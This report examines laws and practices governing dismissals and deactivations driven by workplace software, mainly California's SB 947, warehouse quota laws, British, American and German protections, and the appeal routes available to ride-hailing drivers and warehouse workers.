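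But the reviewer may also rely on the data that produced the output, which is a serious weakness when that data is faulty.

The employer must send the notice as a separate, plain-language document when it tells the employee about the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, name a human contact, and mention the ban on retaliation. It need not include the score, the target or the reason for the decision. The employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data, but the law sets no deadline for the answer and creates no right of appeal.

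SB 947 also forbids employers from using these systems to infer protected characteristics such as race or disability, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. An employer could not, for example, use software to identify likely union supporters and then dismiss them.

### Which dismissals it would reach

Suppose Owen's employer dismisses him after July 2027, and the software still shows 237 items an hour for the Tuesday when the conveyor stopped.

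| How the employer decides | Likely result under SB 947 |
|---|---|
| Software dismisses Owen automatically | Unlawful |
| A manager approves the dismissal without checking anything | Unlawful, if Owen or the state can establish what happened |
| A manager checks the rate against the same scans and confirms it | Probably lawful, with a notice |
| A manager learns of the stoppage and finds the rate misleading | The employer may not use the rate |
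| A supervisor thinks Owen is careless and mentions his rate as a minor reason | Lawful, with no notice |
| A manager reads the raw scans, without a score or ranking | Probably outside the law |

Owen's employer might argue that the law does not cover his rate, because dividing items by hours takes only a calculator. Owen could reply that the software analyses thousands of scans and produces a score for managers to act on. His argument would be stronger if the software also ranked the pickers or recommended a warning. Door-badge records might not be covered if they count as an access tool or a database, but a program that used them to label employees as non-compliant would be harder to exclude.

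The law also leaves at-will employment in place. If the reviewer rejects Owen's rate, the employer can still dismiss him for another lawful reason, or for none. Owen would then have to persuade the authorities that the rate was the real reason. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, which is broader than the law provides.

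Some harmful decisions involve neither discipline nor dismissal. *SB 947* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), a legislative analysis of the bill, gives the example of delivery drivers who lost a bonus because cameras in their vans penalised them when other cars cut them off. Unless a lost bonus counts as discipline, the enacted law would not require anyone to check the footage.

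### Who enforces it

California's labor commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce SB 947. The commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation, which might let Owen keep his job in the meantime. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated decision system, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees a great deal, because the employer holds the records. But an employee who receives no notice may never learn that software was involved.

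The civil penalty is $500 per violation. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier for reviewers, a 15-minute review costs $7.50. An employer considering only that penalty would save money by skipping the review if the chance of paying the penalty was below 1.5%. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal costs, so the deterrent could be larger.

McNerney's office says SB 947 gives employees no private right to sue. A separate California law sometimes lets employees sue for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf. SB 947 does not mention that law, so lawyers may test whether it applies. On the same day, Newsom also signed AB 1883, which restricts workplace surveillance, including software that infers emotions. AB 1883 does let employees sue, according to California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026).

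SB 947 has two main exemptions. A union contract can replace its rules if the contract explicitly waives them and protects employees from algorithmic management in other ways. The law also exempts systems that employers need in order to comply with certain federal requirements on aircraft development, defence, space or national security.

### The 2025 veto and the compromise

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. He agreed that employers could harm workers with unregulated software, but objected that the bill required notices for "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought it went too far in forbidding employers to use customer ratings as the primary input, because ratings can help reward good employees.

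SB 947 dropped the ban on relying mainly on customer ratings and the duty to notify workers and job applicants before using software. Legislators then narrowed the new bill further by removing employees' right to sue, and made several other changes after the June committee analysis.

| | Version of June 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
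| Decisions | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| Human check | An independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly with the same data |
| Data on request | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | No general ban |

Nadia would probably have had protection under the June version. She is unlikely to have it now, because California's Proposition 22 lets ride-hailing companies that meet certain conditions treat drivers as contractors. The law defines employment broadly, as engaging someone or permitting them to work, so a driver whose company did not meet those conditions might still have a claim.

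Business groups opposed both bills. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto of SB 7 and criticised that bill's "sweeping approach" (CalChamber (2025)). A coalition it led similarly objected that SB 947 covered low-risk tools and businesses of every size, would lead to expensive litigation, and might discourage the development of software that reduces bias. The cost objection has some force for a small shop that buys scheduling software and has no personnel department. It is weaker for the final law, because an employer that uses software only as a minor factor does not have to corroborate or notify, and employees cannot sue directly. The law firm CDF Labor Law nevertheless expects the law to add significant obligations to existing rules (*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026)).

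Unions argue that employers already let software make serious decisions without supervision. Their coalition cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, or about 12% of all those surveyed, let it make final decisions alone. Since the question also covered raises, the figure does not measure how many employers dismiss people automatically.

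After the signing, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called SB 947 and three related laws "first-in-the-nation". Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, also welcomed the package but acknowledged that some of the laws were narrow and that legislators had weakened others to pass them. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that there had previously been "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. She overlooked California's warehouse quota law, which had applied since 2022.

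### Warehouse quota laws

California's AB 701 regulates warehouse quotas, whether software or a supervisor enforces them. It covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across warehouses in the state. These employers must give each employee a written description of every quota, including the amount of work, the time allowed and the possible penalty for falling short.

The employer may not discipline someone for missing a quota that it did not disclose. It also may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including reasonable walking time) or following safety rules. If Owen's employer had never told him about the target of 300 items an hour, it could not lawfully warn him for picking 237, even if that count was accurate.

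Under AB 701, employees who believe that a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety rule can request a description of the quota and their own work-speed data for the last 90 days. The employer has 21 days to supply them. If it punishes an employee within 90 days of the employee's first request that year, the punishment is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The newer law, SB 947, does not change these rights, so Owen could use AB 701 to get the detailed figures that SB 947 does not provide.

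This law is harder to apply to rankings, which were at issue when the labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024. Amazon argued that it had no quotas to disclose because it compared workers with their peers, but the commissioner rejected that argument. The fine covered 59,017 violations at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands, or about $100 per violation. Amazon appealed the fine.

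The commissioner's reading fits the law's purpose, because workers who may lose their jobs for being slow need to know how fast they are expected to work. But AB 701 defines a quota as a specified speed or a quantified amount of work, and Amazon can argue that a place in a ranking is neither. A legislature could settle the question by requiring employers to publish a minimum speed above which nobody faces discipline.

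New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws. Minnesota's definition of a quota also covers systems that divide a worker's time into periods on and off task, so its law is easier to apply to idle-time rules.

### Unfair dismissal in Britain

British law on unfair dismissal applies whether or not the employer used a tool that counts as an automated decision system. The employer must show that it dismissed the employee for a potentially fair reason, such as poor performance or misconduct. An employment tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient for dismissal.

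In a misconduct case, the tribunal normally considers whether the employer honestly believed the accusation, had reasonable grounds and investigated properly. It asks similar questions about poor performance, including whether the employee had a warning and a chance to improve. An employer that dismissed Owen over the 237 figure without asking about the conveyor would probably lose. It could use the scanner log as evidence, but it would still need to investigate.

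The tribunal decides whether dismissal was within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer, not whether it would have dismissed Owen itself. If the employer had corrected the figure, warned Owen several times and offered training, the tribunal could uphold his dismissal even if many other employers would have considered it harsh.

A tribunal can also reduce compensation if a fair process might have led to the same result. Suppose Owen's losses are £10,000, but there was a 60% chance that he would have lost his job after a proper investigation. He might receive only £4,000 for those losses.

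Employees have needed two years' service to bring most unfair dismissal claims. The Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces this to six months from 1 January 2027, which will help many warehouse workers who lose their jobs before completing two years.

### Discrimination law in the United States

An American employer can dismiss at-will employees for a poor score unless the score is discriminatory. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits intentional discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also prohibits disparate impact on these grounds, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, unless the employer shows that its rule is job-related and necessary for the business. Even a necessary rule may be unlawful if the employer refuses an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

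Suppose a speed rule leads a warehouse to dismiss 8 of its 400 male pickers (2%) and 20 of its 200 female pickers (10%). Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the selection rate is the share of workers who keep their jobs, the speed rule passes easily, because the women's rate of 90% is about 92% of the men's rate of 98%. Yet women are dismissed at five times the rate of men, and the difference is over four standard deviations, far more than chance would normally produce. A worker would therefore do better to rely on the statistical test than on the four-fifths rule.

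The employer could defend the rule by showing that the job requires the speed the rule demands. The women might answer that the software assigned them heavier goods, or that speed adjusted for weight would measure productivity just as well. Either argument would require data on other pickers, which is difficult for one employee to obtain before suing.

Disability law can protect an individual without any comparison between groups. If Owen has a bowel disease, his employer may have to stop counting extra toilet visits as idle time, as a reasonable accommodation. The employer generally does not have to lower a production standard that applies to everyone, so it could still dismiss him if his corrected rate was too low.

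In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order did not repeal Title VII, and workers can still bring their own cases, but they are less likely to get the government's help. California, by contrast, finalised two sets of AI regulations in 2025, according to the National Law Review. One set, in force since October 2025, explicitly applies the state's discrimination law to automated decisions about employees and requires employers to keep the relevant data for four years.

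### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, staff in workplaces with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the council must agree before an employer introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts read this as covering any technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer bought it for another purpose. A stock scanner that records who scanned each item would be covered.

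If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with an impartial chair decides. The council can ask a court to stop an employer that goes ahead without agreement. It might accept scanners on condition that managers see only team averages, or that nobody is warned over a single bad day. Such limits could prevent Owen's problem, whereas SB 947 applies only when the employer decides to discipline or dismiss him.

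The council's agreement does not make every kind of monitoring lawful. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a system that continuously recorded the work steps of insurance claims staff, even though a conciliation board had approved it. The court thought the recording intruded too far on the employees' privacy rights.

The employer must also consult the council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without consultation is void. The council can object but usually cannot prevent the dismissal. It also cannot always keep monitoring data out of court. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court allowed an employer to use openly recorded video against a foundry worker accused of falsely claiming to have worked a shift, even though a workplace agreement restricted use of the footage.

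Fewer than half of German private-sector employees have a works council. The others still have rights under data protection law and, after six months in the job, protection against unfair dismissal in all but the smallest firms, but nobody negotiates the software's settings for them.

### Privacy rules in California and Britain

California's privacy agency issued the state's other set of regulations, which covers both Owen and Nadia. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using automated systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those systems. Significant decisions include suspending or dismissing employees and independent contractors. The rules apply mainly to larger businesses, and only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

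These rules do not apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must give workers notice before using the software and explain its logic on request. It must also let workers opt out, although in dismissal cases it may instead let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

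These rules will give contractors some of the protection they lost when legislators removed them from SB 947. A platform that deactivated Nadia by software alone would have to offer her an opt-out or a human appeal. But the appeal could come after the deactivation, and a platform with a genuine human reviewer would have no obligations to her under this part of the rules. From July 2027, SB 947 will ban decisions about employees made solely by software, and the privacy rules will remain in force.

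Britain has loosened its limits on decisions made solely by software. After leaving the EU it kept the GDPR, including Article 22's general prohibition on serious decisions of this kind. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with rules that took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make most such decisions on a wider range of legal grounds, including their own legitimate interests. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

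Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records or biometric data used to identify someone. A platform that automatically removed a courier over a failed face check would probably need explicit consent or a specific legal basis. These limits do not normally cover decisions based on ratings or pick rates.

A British employer could now dismiss Owen by software without necessarily breaking data protection law, if it offered him the safeguards afterwards. If he had worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal, a tribunal would still ask what the employer had investigated before dismissing him.

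## How workers contest a decision and how often they succeed

Ride-hailing drivers in Seattle who had a union's help got their accounts back in about 80% of cases. In Chicago, platforms have reinstated about 3.5% of all the drivers they removed since 2019. Much of the gap is because the two figures cover different groups of drivers, but a worker's chances also depend on which ways of contesting the decision are available to them. Most workers appeal to the company first, because it is free and some later options require it.

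| Route | Who can use it | Time limit | Cost to the worker | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the company | Most platform workers and many employees | Set by the company; 90 days under Seattle's ordinance | None | Account or job back |
| Driver Resource Center, Washington State | Ride-hailing drivers blocked for at least three days, with exceptions | Set by agreement with each company | None | Account back, lost earnings |
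| Union grievance | Employees with a union contract | Often a week or two | None beyond union dues | Job back, back pay or a milder penalty |
| Data access request | People in the EU and Britain | None | Normally none | A copy of the data |
| Complaint to Seattle's regulator | Couriers and many other app workers, normally after an appeal | Three years | None | Account back, or a new decision |
| Private arbitration | US workers whose contracts require it | Usually the same as in court | Often only a filing fee | Whatever a court could award that person |
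| Employment tribunal, Britain | Employees with enough service | Three months, rising to six | No fee, but a lawyer costs extra | Compensation, rarely the job back |

### Saving the evidence

Drivers need to save evidence before they are deactivated, because deactivation usually cuts off access to the messages and trip records in the app. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Workers Guide to Deactivation Rights* (2025) advises workers to take screenshots of their offers, routes, pay and messages and to keep them outside the app. A courier accused of taking too long could then show her route and how long she waited at the restaurant. Drivers also need to save their earnings statements. Rao and colleagues found that the drivers' union in Washington State struggled to calculate back pay for drivers who could no longer open their accounts.

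The guide recommends a short, polite and factual appeal, partly because a judge may read it later. It also advises workers to resend any evidence they supplied during the investigation, since the company may not look at the earlier messages. Workers who wait for the company's records before appealing may find a claim that is easy to disprove, but they also spend longer without work. If a company in Seattle fails to keep or hand over the required records, the law presumes that it broke the rules unless the company proves otherwise.

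### Appeals inside the company

Uber drivers appeal through the app's Review Center. According to Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026), the Review Center shows drivers why they were deactivated and lets them upload videos, photos and documents. Uber says that a person evaluates every appeal. The company has also started telling drivers about some complaints before it decides whether to deactivate them. Wishnia explains in *NYC App-Based Drivers* that a banner stays in the app for seven days and that the driver can give their side on a form. At Lyft, a second member of the safety team reviews the evidence if a driver appeals.

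Uber's Review Center does not generally cover failed background checks. Uber treats these as a loss of eligibility rather than a deactivation, unless local law defines them differently. This is a large gap because drivers often lose access over background checks.

A human reviewer can also repeat or introduce a mistake. Uber removed Aiesha Knowles, a Chicago driver, for submitting a fake driving licence, when she had sent a genuine temporary one. She appealed electronically and lost. Uber restored her account only after a television station asked about it, and paid her an estimate of three months' earnings. The company told the station that a person, not AI, had wrongly judged the licence fraudulent (Knowles and Green (2026), in *Uber deactivation blunder*).

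Uber's description of its appeals process gives no success rate. The best outside figure comes from Chicago's city records. Platforms there removed more than 30,000 drivers between January 2019 and July 2026 and reinstated about 3.5% of them, according to POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026). The records include drivers who never appealed, so appeals could succeed considerably more often than that.

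In the New York Taxi Workers Alliance's survey, 95% of the 154 drivers who had appealed to Uber were still without their accounts, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, says it won reinstatement in 90% of its New York cases in 2024. Uber said it could not confirm the Guild's count of reinstated drivers.

### The Proposition 22 lawsuit

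Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that lets Uber treat its California drivers as contractors, also requires companies to offer an appeals process to drivers they remove. It does not specify what that process must include, and no state agency is responsible for enforcing the measure, according to CalMatters (2026). On 20 April 2026, Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber in San Francisco, claiming that the company offers no meaningful appeal.

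The association says that drivers who appeal first reach chatbots, then agents who read from a script and have no power to help. One of its examples is Devins Baker, whom Uber removed for reckless driving in December 2024. He had given about 18,000 rides and had a rating of 4.96. He thinks the complaint came from a passenger who wasn't wearing a seat belt and fell when Baker braked to avoid a collision. He says Uber gave him no chance to appeal (Miami Herald's *New lawsuit alleges Uber is violating drivers' rights*). Another driver, Mirwais Noory, said he had tried unsuccessfully to show Uber his dashcam video.

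Uber called the suit a baseless "publicity stunt" and said it provides a clear appeals process. As evidence, it cited its description of the Review Center, published three days before the suit. Uber removed Baker and Noory in late 2024, so its current process could be better than the one they went through. A court would need to see what happened to a large number of appeals, including how often reviewers opened the driver's evidence.

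The association wants appeals for thousands of removed drivers, and reinstatement and back pay for those whom Uber removed unfairly. It also argues that a company that breaks Proposition 22 can't use the measure to treat drivers as contractors. This second claim is harder to win because the measure makes contractor status depend on four conditions, such as letting drivers refuse any ride request, and sets out the duty to provide appeals in a separate section. Uber could therefore argue that a poor appeals process breaks the law without turning drivers into employees. The association can partly answer this argument because it also accuses Uber of forbidding drivers to decline some rides (JURIST's *California ride-share driver group sues Uber*). In April the case had no trial date, and press coverage up to early December mentions no ruling.

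### Help from a representative

Washington State gives ride-hailing drivers a representative and, if necessary, a neutral decision-maker. Seattle introduced the scheme in July 2021, and a state law replaced it in 2023. The Drivers Union, an affiliate of the Teamsters union, runs the centre that represents drivers. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (2023) sets out the procedure for Uber.

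Suppose Nadia drives for Uber in Washington, and a passenger claims that she ran a red light.

1. On 2 March Uber closes her account. She saves that day's dashcam video and her last 12 weeks of earnings statements, and appeals in the app.
2. On 6 March Uber rejects the appeal. She calls the Drivers Union, where a representative interviews her and collects her evidence.
3. On 10 March the union asks Uber for details. Uber has two weeks to reply.
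4. On 24 March Uber names the junction, and Nadia's video shows a green light. The union files an appeal, and the two sides have 30 days to settle it informally.
5. On 20 April Uber restores her account and agrees to pay her lost earnings. She had earned $7,560 in the 84 days before her removal, or $90 a day, so 49 days without work come to $4,410 plus interest.

If the talks had failed, Uber would have had to show just cause to a panel that included a neutral third party. Most cases settle before reaching a panel, according to Rao and colleagues, and a driver who needs money quickly may accept less than the full amount.

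Nadia could not have used this route if Uber had accused her of lengthening trips to raise the fare. The state's scheme excludes allegations of deliberate fraud, as well as assault, harassment and discrimination (Washington State Department of Labor &amp; Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*). Drivers accused of these offences have to use the company's own appeal or go to arbitration or court.

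### What the Seattle study found

*Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) evaluated the Seattle scheme up to January 2023, using 1,420 cases, a telephone survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. About 80% of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). Rao and colleagues cite this figure as the share of all appealed deactivations that platforms overturn, but it applies only to drivers with representation.

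Half of the drivers who got their accounts back waited at least 111 days. A full-time Texas driver would lose $565 a week, or about $9,000 over 111 days. A driver deactivated by mistake would still bear that loss if reinstated without back pay.

One reason for the high success rate is that more than half the deactivations were for what the researchers considered minor issues. These included expired licences, scans uploaded instead of original documents, and false results in background checks. About 44% of the cases concerned safety, including passengers' complaints.

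The 80% does not show how much the union's help improved drivers' chances, because Yoon-Hendricks gives no matching rate for drivers without help. Lyft also objected that the study ignored the other ways to request a review, and the union assessed cases before taking them on. According to Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report*, 2,962 drivers came to the centre with all kinds of problems in the scheme's first six months, and staff identified 560 unwarranted deactivations and represented 479 drivers. By the end of the year, 140 of the drivers represented (29%) had their accounts back, though many of the other cases were probably still open.

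If a union chooses to represent drivers with stronger cases, they can win much more often than unrepresented drivers even if representation has no effect. Suppose drivers with strong cases have an 80% chance of winning and drivers with weak cases have a 10% chance, with or without help. If the union represents only the drivers with strong cases, they would win eight times as often as the rest.

To test fairly whether representation helps, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) offered a law student's help at random to people in Massachusetts appealing over unemployment benefits. Of those offered help, 76% won, compared with 72% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the others found help elsewhere, so the experiment probably understated the effect of having a representative.

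Representation may matter more to a driver who cannot get any answer from the company. Anwar Abdella lost his Uber account in September 2022, after two drunk passengers attacked him and then called the police. The police found that he was not at fault, but he said Uber ignored him until the centre helped him get a response the following March. Uber restored his account that August. The union also explains accusations to drivers in their own language, which can help even drivers who lose their cases.

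### Grievances and arbitration for union members

A union contract with a just-cause rule would give Owen a similar procedure. He would file a written grievance, often within a week or two, and his union would argue the case before increasingly senior managers. If the two sides did not agree, the union could take the grievance to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both. The union and the employer usually split the arbitrator's fee, which can be several thousand dollars. The arbitrator can order the employer to reinstate Owen with back pay, or replace the dismissal with a suspension.

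Studies of American arbitration awards have generally found that arbitrators reinstate dismissed employees in about half of the cases they decide. This does not mean that union members do worse than Seattle's drivers, because unions and employers settle most of the easy cases before they reach an arbitrator, whereas the Seattle figure includes easy cases such as expired licences. Arbitrators also hear cases about theft, fraud and violence, which are harder to win and which Washington's scheme excludes.

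The union normally decides whether a case goes to arbitration. It must treat members fairly, but it may drop Owen's case if it thinks he will lose or if the cost is too high for a minor warning.

### Data requests, regulators and tribunals

Workers in the EU and Britain should request their data as soon as they lose access, because the company's reply can take up to three months and may be incomplete. In Washington, Uber must answer drivers' questions about a deactivation within two weeks.

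A regulator's help is usually free but limited. In Seattle, a worker must normally appeal to the company first, and can complain to the city once the company replies or 14 days have passed, whichever is sooner. Most of the deactivations that workers report to the city involve alleged egregious misconduct, and until June 2027 the city can check only the company's procedure.

Data protection authorities can impose much larger penalties, but they work slowly. The 171 French drivers who complained about Uber in 2020 waited six years for a fine, and the money does not go to them.

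In Britain, Owen would normally appeal to a more senior manager and then try conciliation before bringing a tribunal claim. The tribunal could increase his compensation by up to 25% if his employer had unreasonably ignored the official code on disciplinary procedures, or reduce it by up to 25% if he had unreasonably failed to appeal. In Australia, platform workers have 21 days to apply to the Fair Work Commission. The Commission has decided too few of these cases so far to give a success rate.

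### Arbitration clauses and mass filings

Many American platforms and employers require workers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. Workers usually accept this when they sign up. Some contracts let them opt out, but few new drivers are thinking about a future lawsuit. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce such agreements. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court held that courts must do so even when an employment contract forbids workers to bring claims together.

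As a result, most workers with these contracts cannot bring a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. Few lawyers would take a case for one driver who lost $3,000, but a lawyer might take one for 10,000 such drivers because $30 million is at stake. The act exempts some transport workers, and courts have applied the exemption to drivers who deliver Amazon packages on the last leg of an interstate journey. They have mostly refused to apply it to ride-hailing drivers, whose trips are usually local.

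Lawyers responded by filing thousands of individual claims at once. Arbitration contracts typically make the company pay most of the fees, partly because courts may refuse to enforce a clause that makes claims unaffordable for workers. When thousands of DoorDash couriers filed claims in 2019, the company refused to pay the $1,900 fee for each one. In February 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees before any hearing. More than 60,000 Uber drivers had filed or planned to file claims when the company disclosed in 2019 that it expected to pay between $146 million and $170 million to settle with most of them.

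Those claims were about whether the workers were employees, a question with much the same answer for everyone. Deactivations are harder to contest in a mass filing because lawyers have to examine each driver's trips and complaints. A mass filing would work better against a problem all the drivers share, such as the lack of a proper appeal. Companies are also under less pressure to settle because they have rewritten their contracts so that a few test cases go first, and because arbitration providers have cut their initial fees for mass filings.

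Public authorities can still sue, because they never signed the drivers' contracts. A California appeals court confirmed this in a case against Uber and Lyft, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Court of Appeal unanimously denies Uber and Lyft attempt* (2023). Lyft later agreed to pay $272.5 million to settle the state's claims that it had misclassified drivers and denied them wages and benefits (Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit*). The same principle may help Rideshare Drivers United because it is suing as an association. Its lawyer hopes a ruling against Uber would help drivers in their individual arbitrations.

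### Acting together

Workers can share the work of gathering evidence. Rao and colleagues built FareShare for the Drivers Union to collect a driver's trip records and calculate lost earnings. The union's staff had needed 25 minutes to gather a driver's earnings from screenshots and two or three hours to write a report. FareShare could cut both tasks to a total of about five minutes. In three months 178 people signed up, but security warnings from the platforms made some drivers afraid of connecting their accounts to outside software.

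Pooled data can also reveal patterns that no single driver could see. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined the records of 258 British Uber drivers and found that the company kept as much as 50% of the fare on some trips. Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files, so the researchers had to write software to make it readable. The same approach could show whether fraud flags are more common in certain areas or at night, if companies disclose the flags.

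Strikes press a company to change its general policies more than to reverse individual decisions. Hundreds of New York drivers held a one-day strike in 2024 because Uber and Lyft were locking them out of the apps for short periods, which the drivers saw as a way to avoid a pay rise. Striking is risky for contractors because federal labour law does not protect them from losing their accounts in retaliation. Tia Koonse of the UCLA Labor Center told the Economic Hardship Reporting Project and Capital & Main that removing one driver may be enough to deter others from organising.

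Bargaining can change the rules before anyone loses work. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS forbids dismissing a driver solely on the basis of location-tracking data, except in cases of dishonesty. Owen's union could ask for a similar rule about scanner data. Illinois passed a law in August 2026 that lets ride-hailing drivers form a union and have it represent them in appeals. Massachusetts and California also let drivers unionise. Buhl (2026), in *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*, attributes the California campaign to low pay, fuel prices and the secrecy of pay calculations.

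The representative's independence matters in such negotiations. The Washington State Legislature barred ride-hailing companies from funding or controlling the drivers' centre. In New York, Uber developed its review panel with the Independent Drivers Guild. The Guild opposed the city's just-cause bill, arguing that the bill would undermine this review process. The Taxi Workers Alliance calls the Guild a company union. The Guild may still win many cases, but drivers have reason to ask whether it would challenge Uber over a rule the company wants to keep.

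### What reversal rates can show

The published success rates differ so much mainly because they cover different cases.

| Cases counted | Share who got their account or job back | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers removed in Chicago, 2019 to July 2026 | About 3.5% | Many may never have appealed |
| Uber drivers in the New York survey who had appealed | About 5% | Drivers already back at work had little reason to answer |
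| Independent Drivers Guild cases, New York, 2024 | 90%, by its own count | Includes late inspections and missing paperwork |
| Drivers with union help, Seattle, 2021 to January 2023 | About 80% | The union assessed the cases first |
| Dismissals decided by US labour arbitrators | About half | The easier cases had already settled |

The two New York figures are especially far apart. If 90% of all drivers who appealed had won, those who lost would need to be about 170 times as likely as those who won to answer the survey for it to show a 5% success rate. That is possible if the union mainly reached drivers who were still locked out. Differences in the cases probably explain part of the gap too, because a driver can fix a missing document much more easily than disprove a passenger's accusation.

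Even an accurate reversal rate is a poor measure of how many removals are wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 drivers, 100 of them appeal and 80 win. If the reviewers decided every appeal correctly, 80 of those 100 removals were wrong. Nobody reviewed the other 900, so the share of all removals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

The reviewers may also be mistaken. Such a calculation would count Aiesha Knowles's removal as correct because her appeal failed, even though her licence was genuine. It would also count a removal as wrongful if the driver got her account back after renewing an expired licence, although the company was right to block her. Companies should therefore record whether they reversed a decision because it was wrong, because the driver fixed the problem or because a settlement was cheaper than a hearing.

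Comparing reversal rates between groups can reveal possible bias that deactivation rates don't show. In Seattle, Schwartz and colleagues found that platforms deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but that drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. They concluded that platforms were deactivating drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. The difference might also reflect which drivers came to the centre. To separate the two explanations, an independent reviewer would have to examine a random sample of all deactivations, including those nobody appealed.
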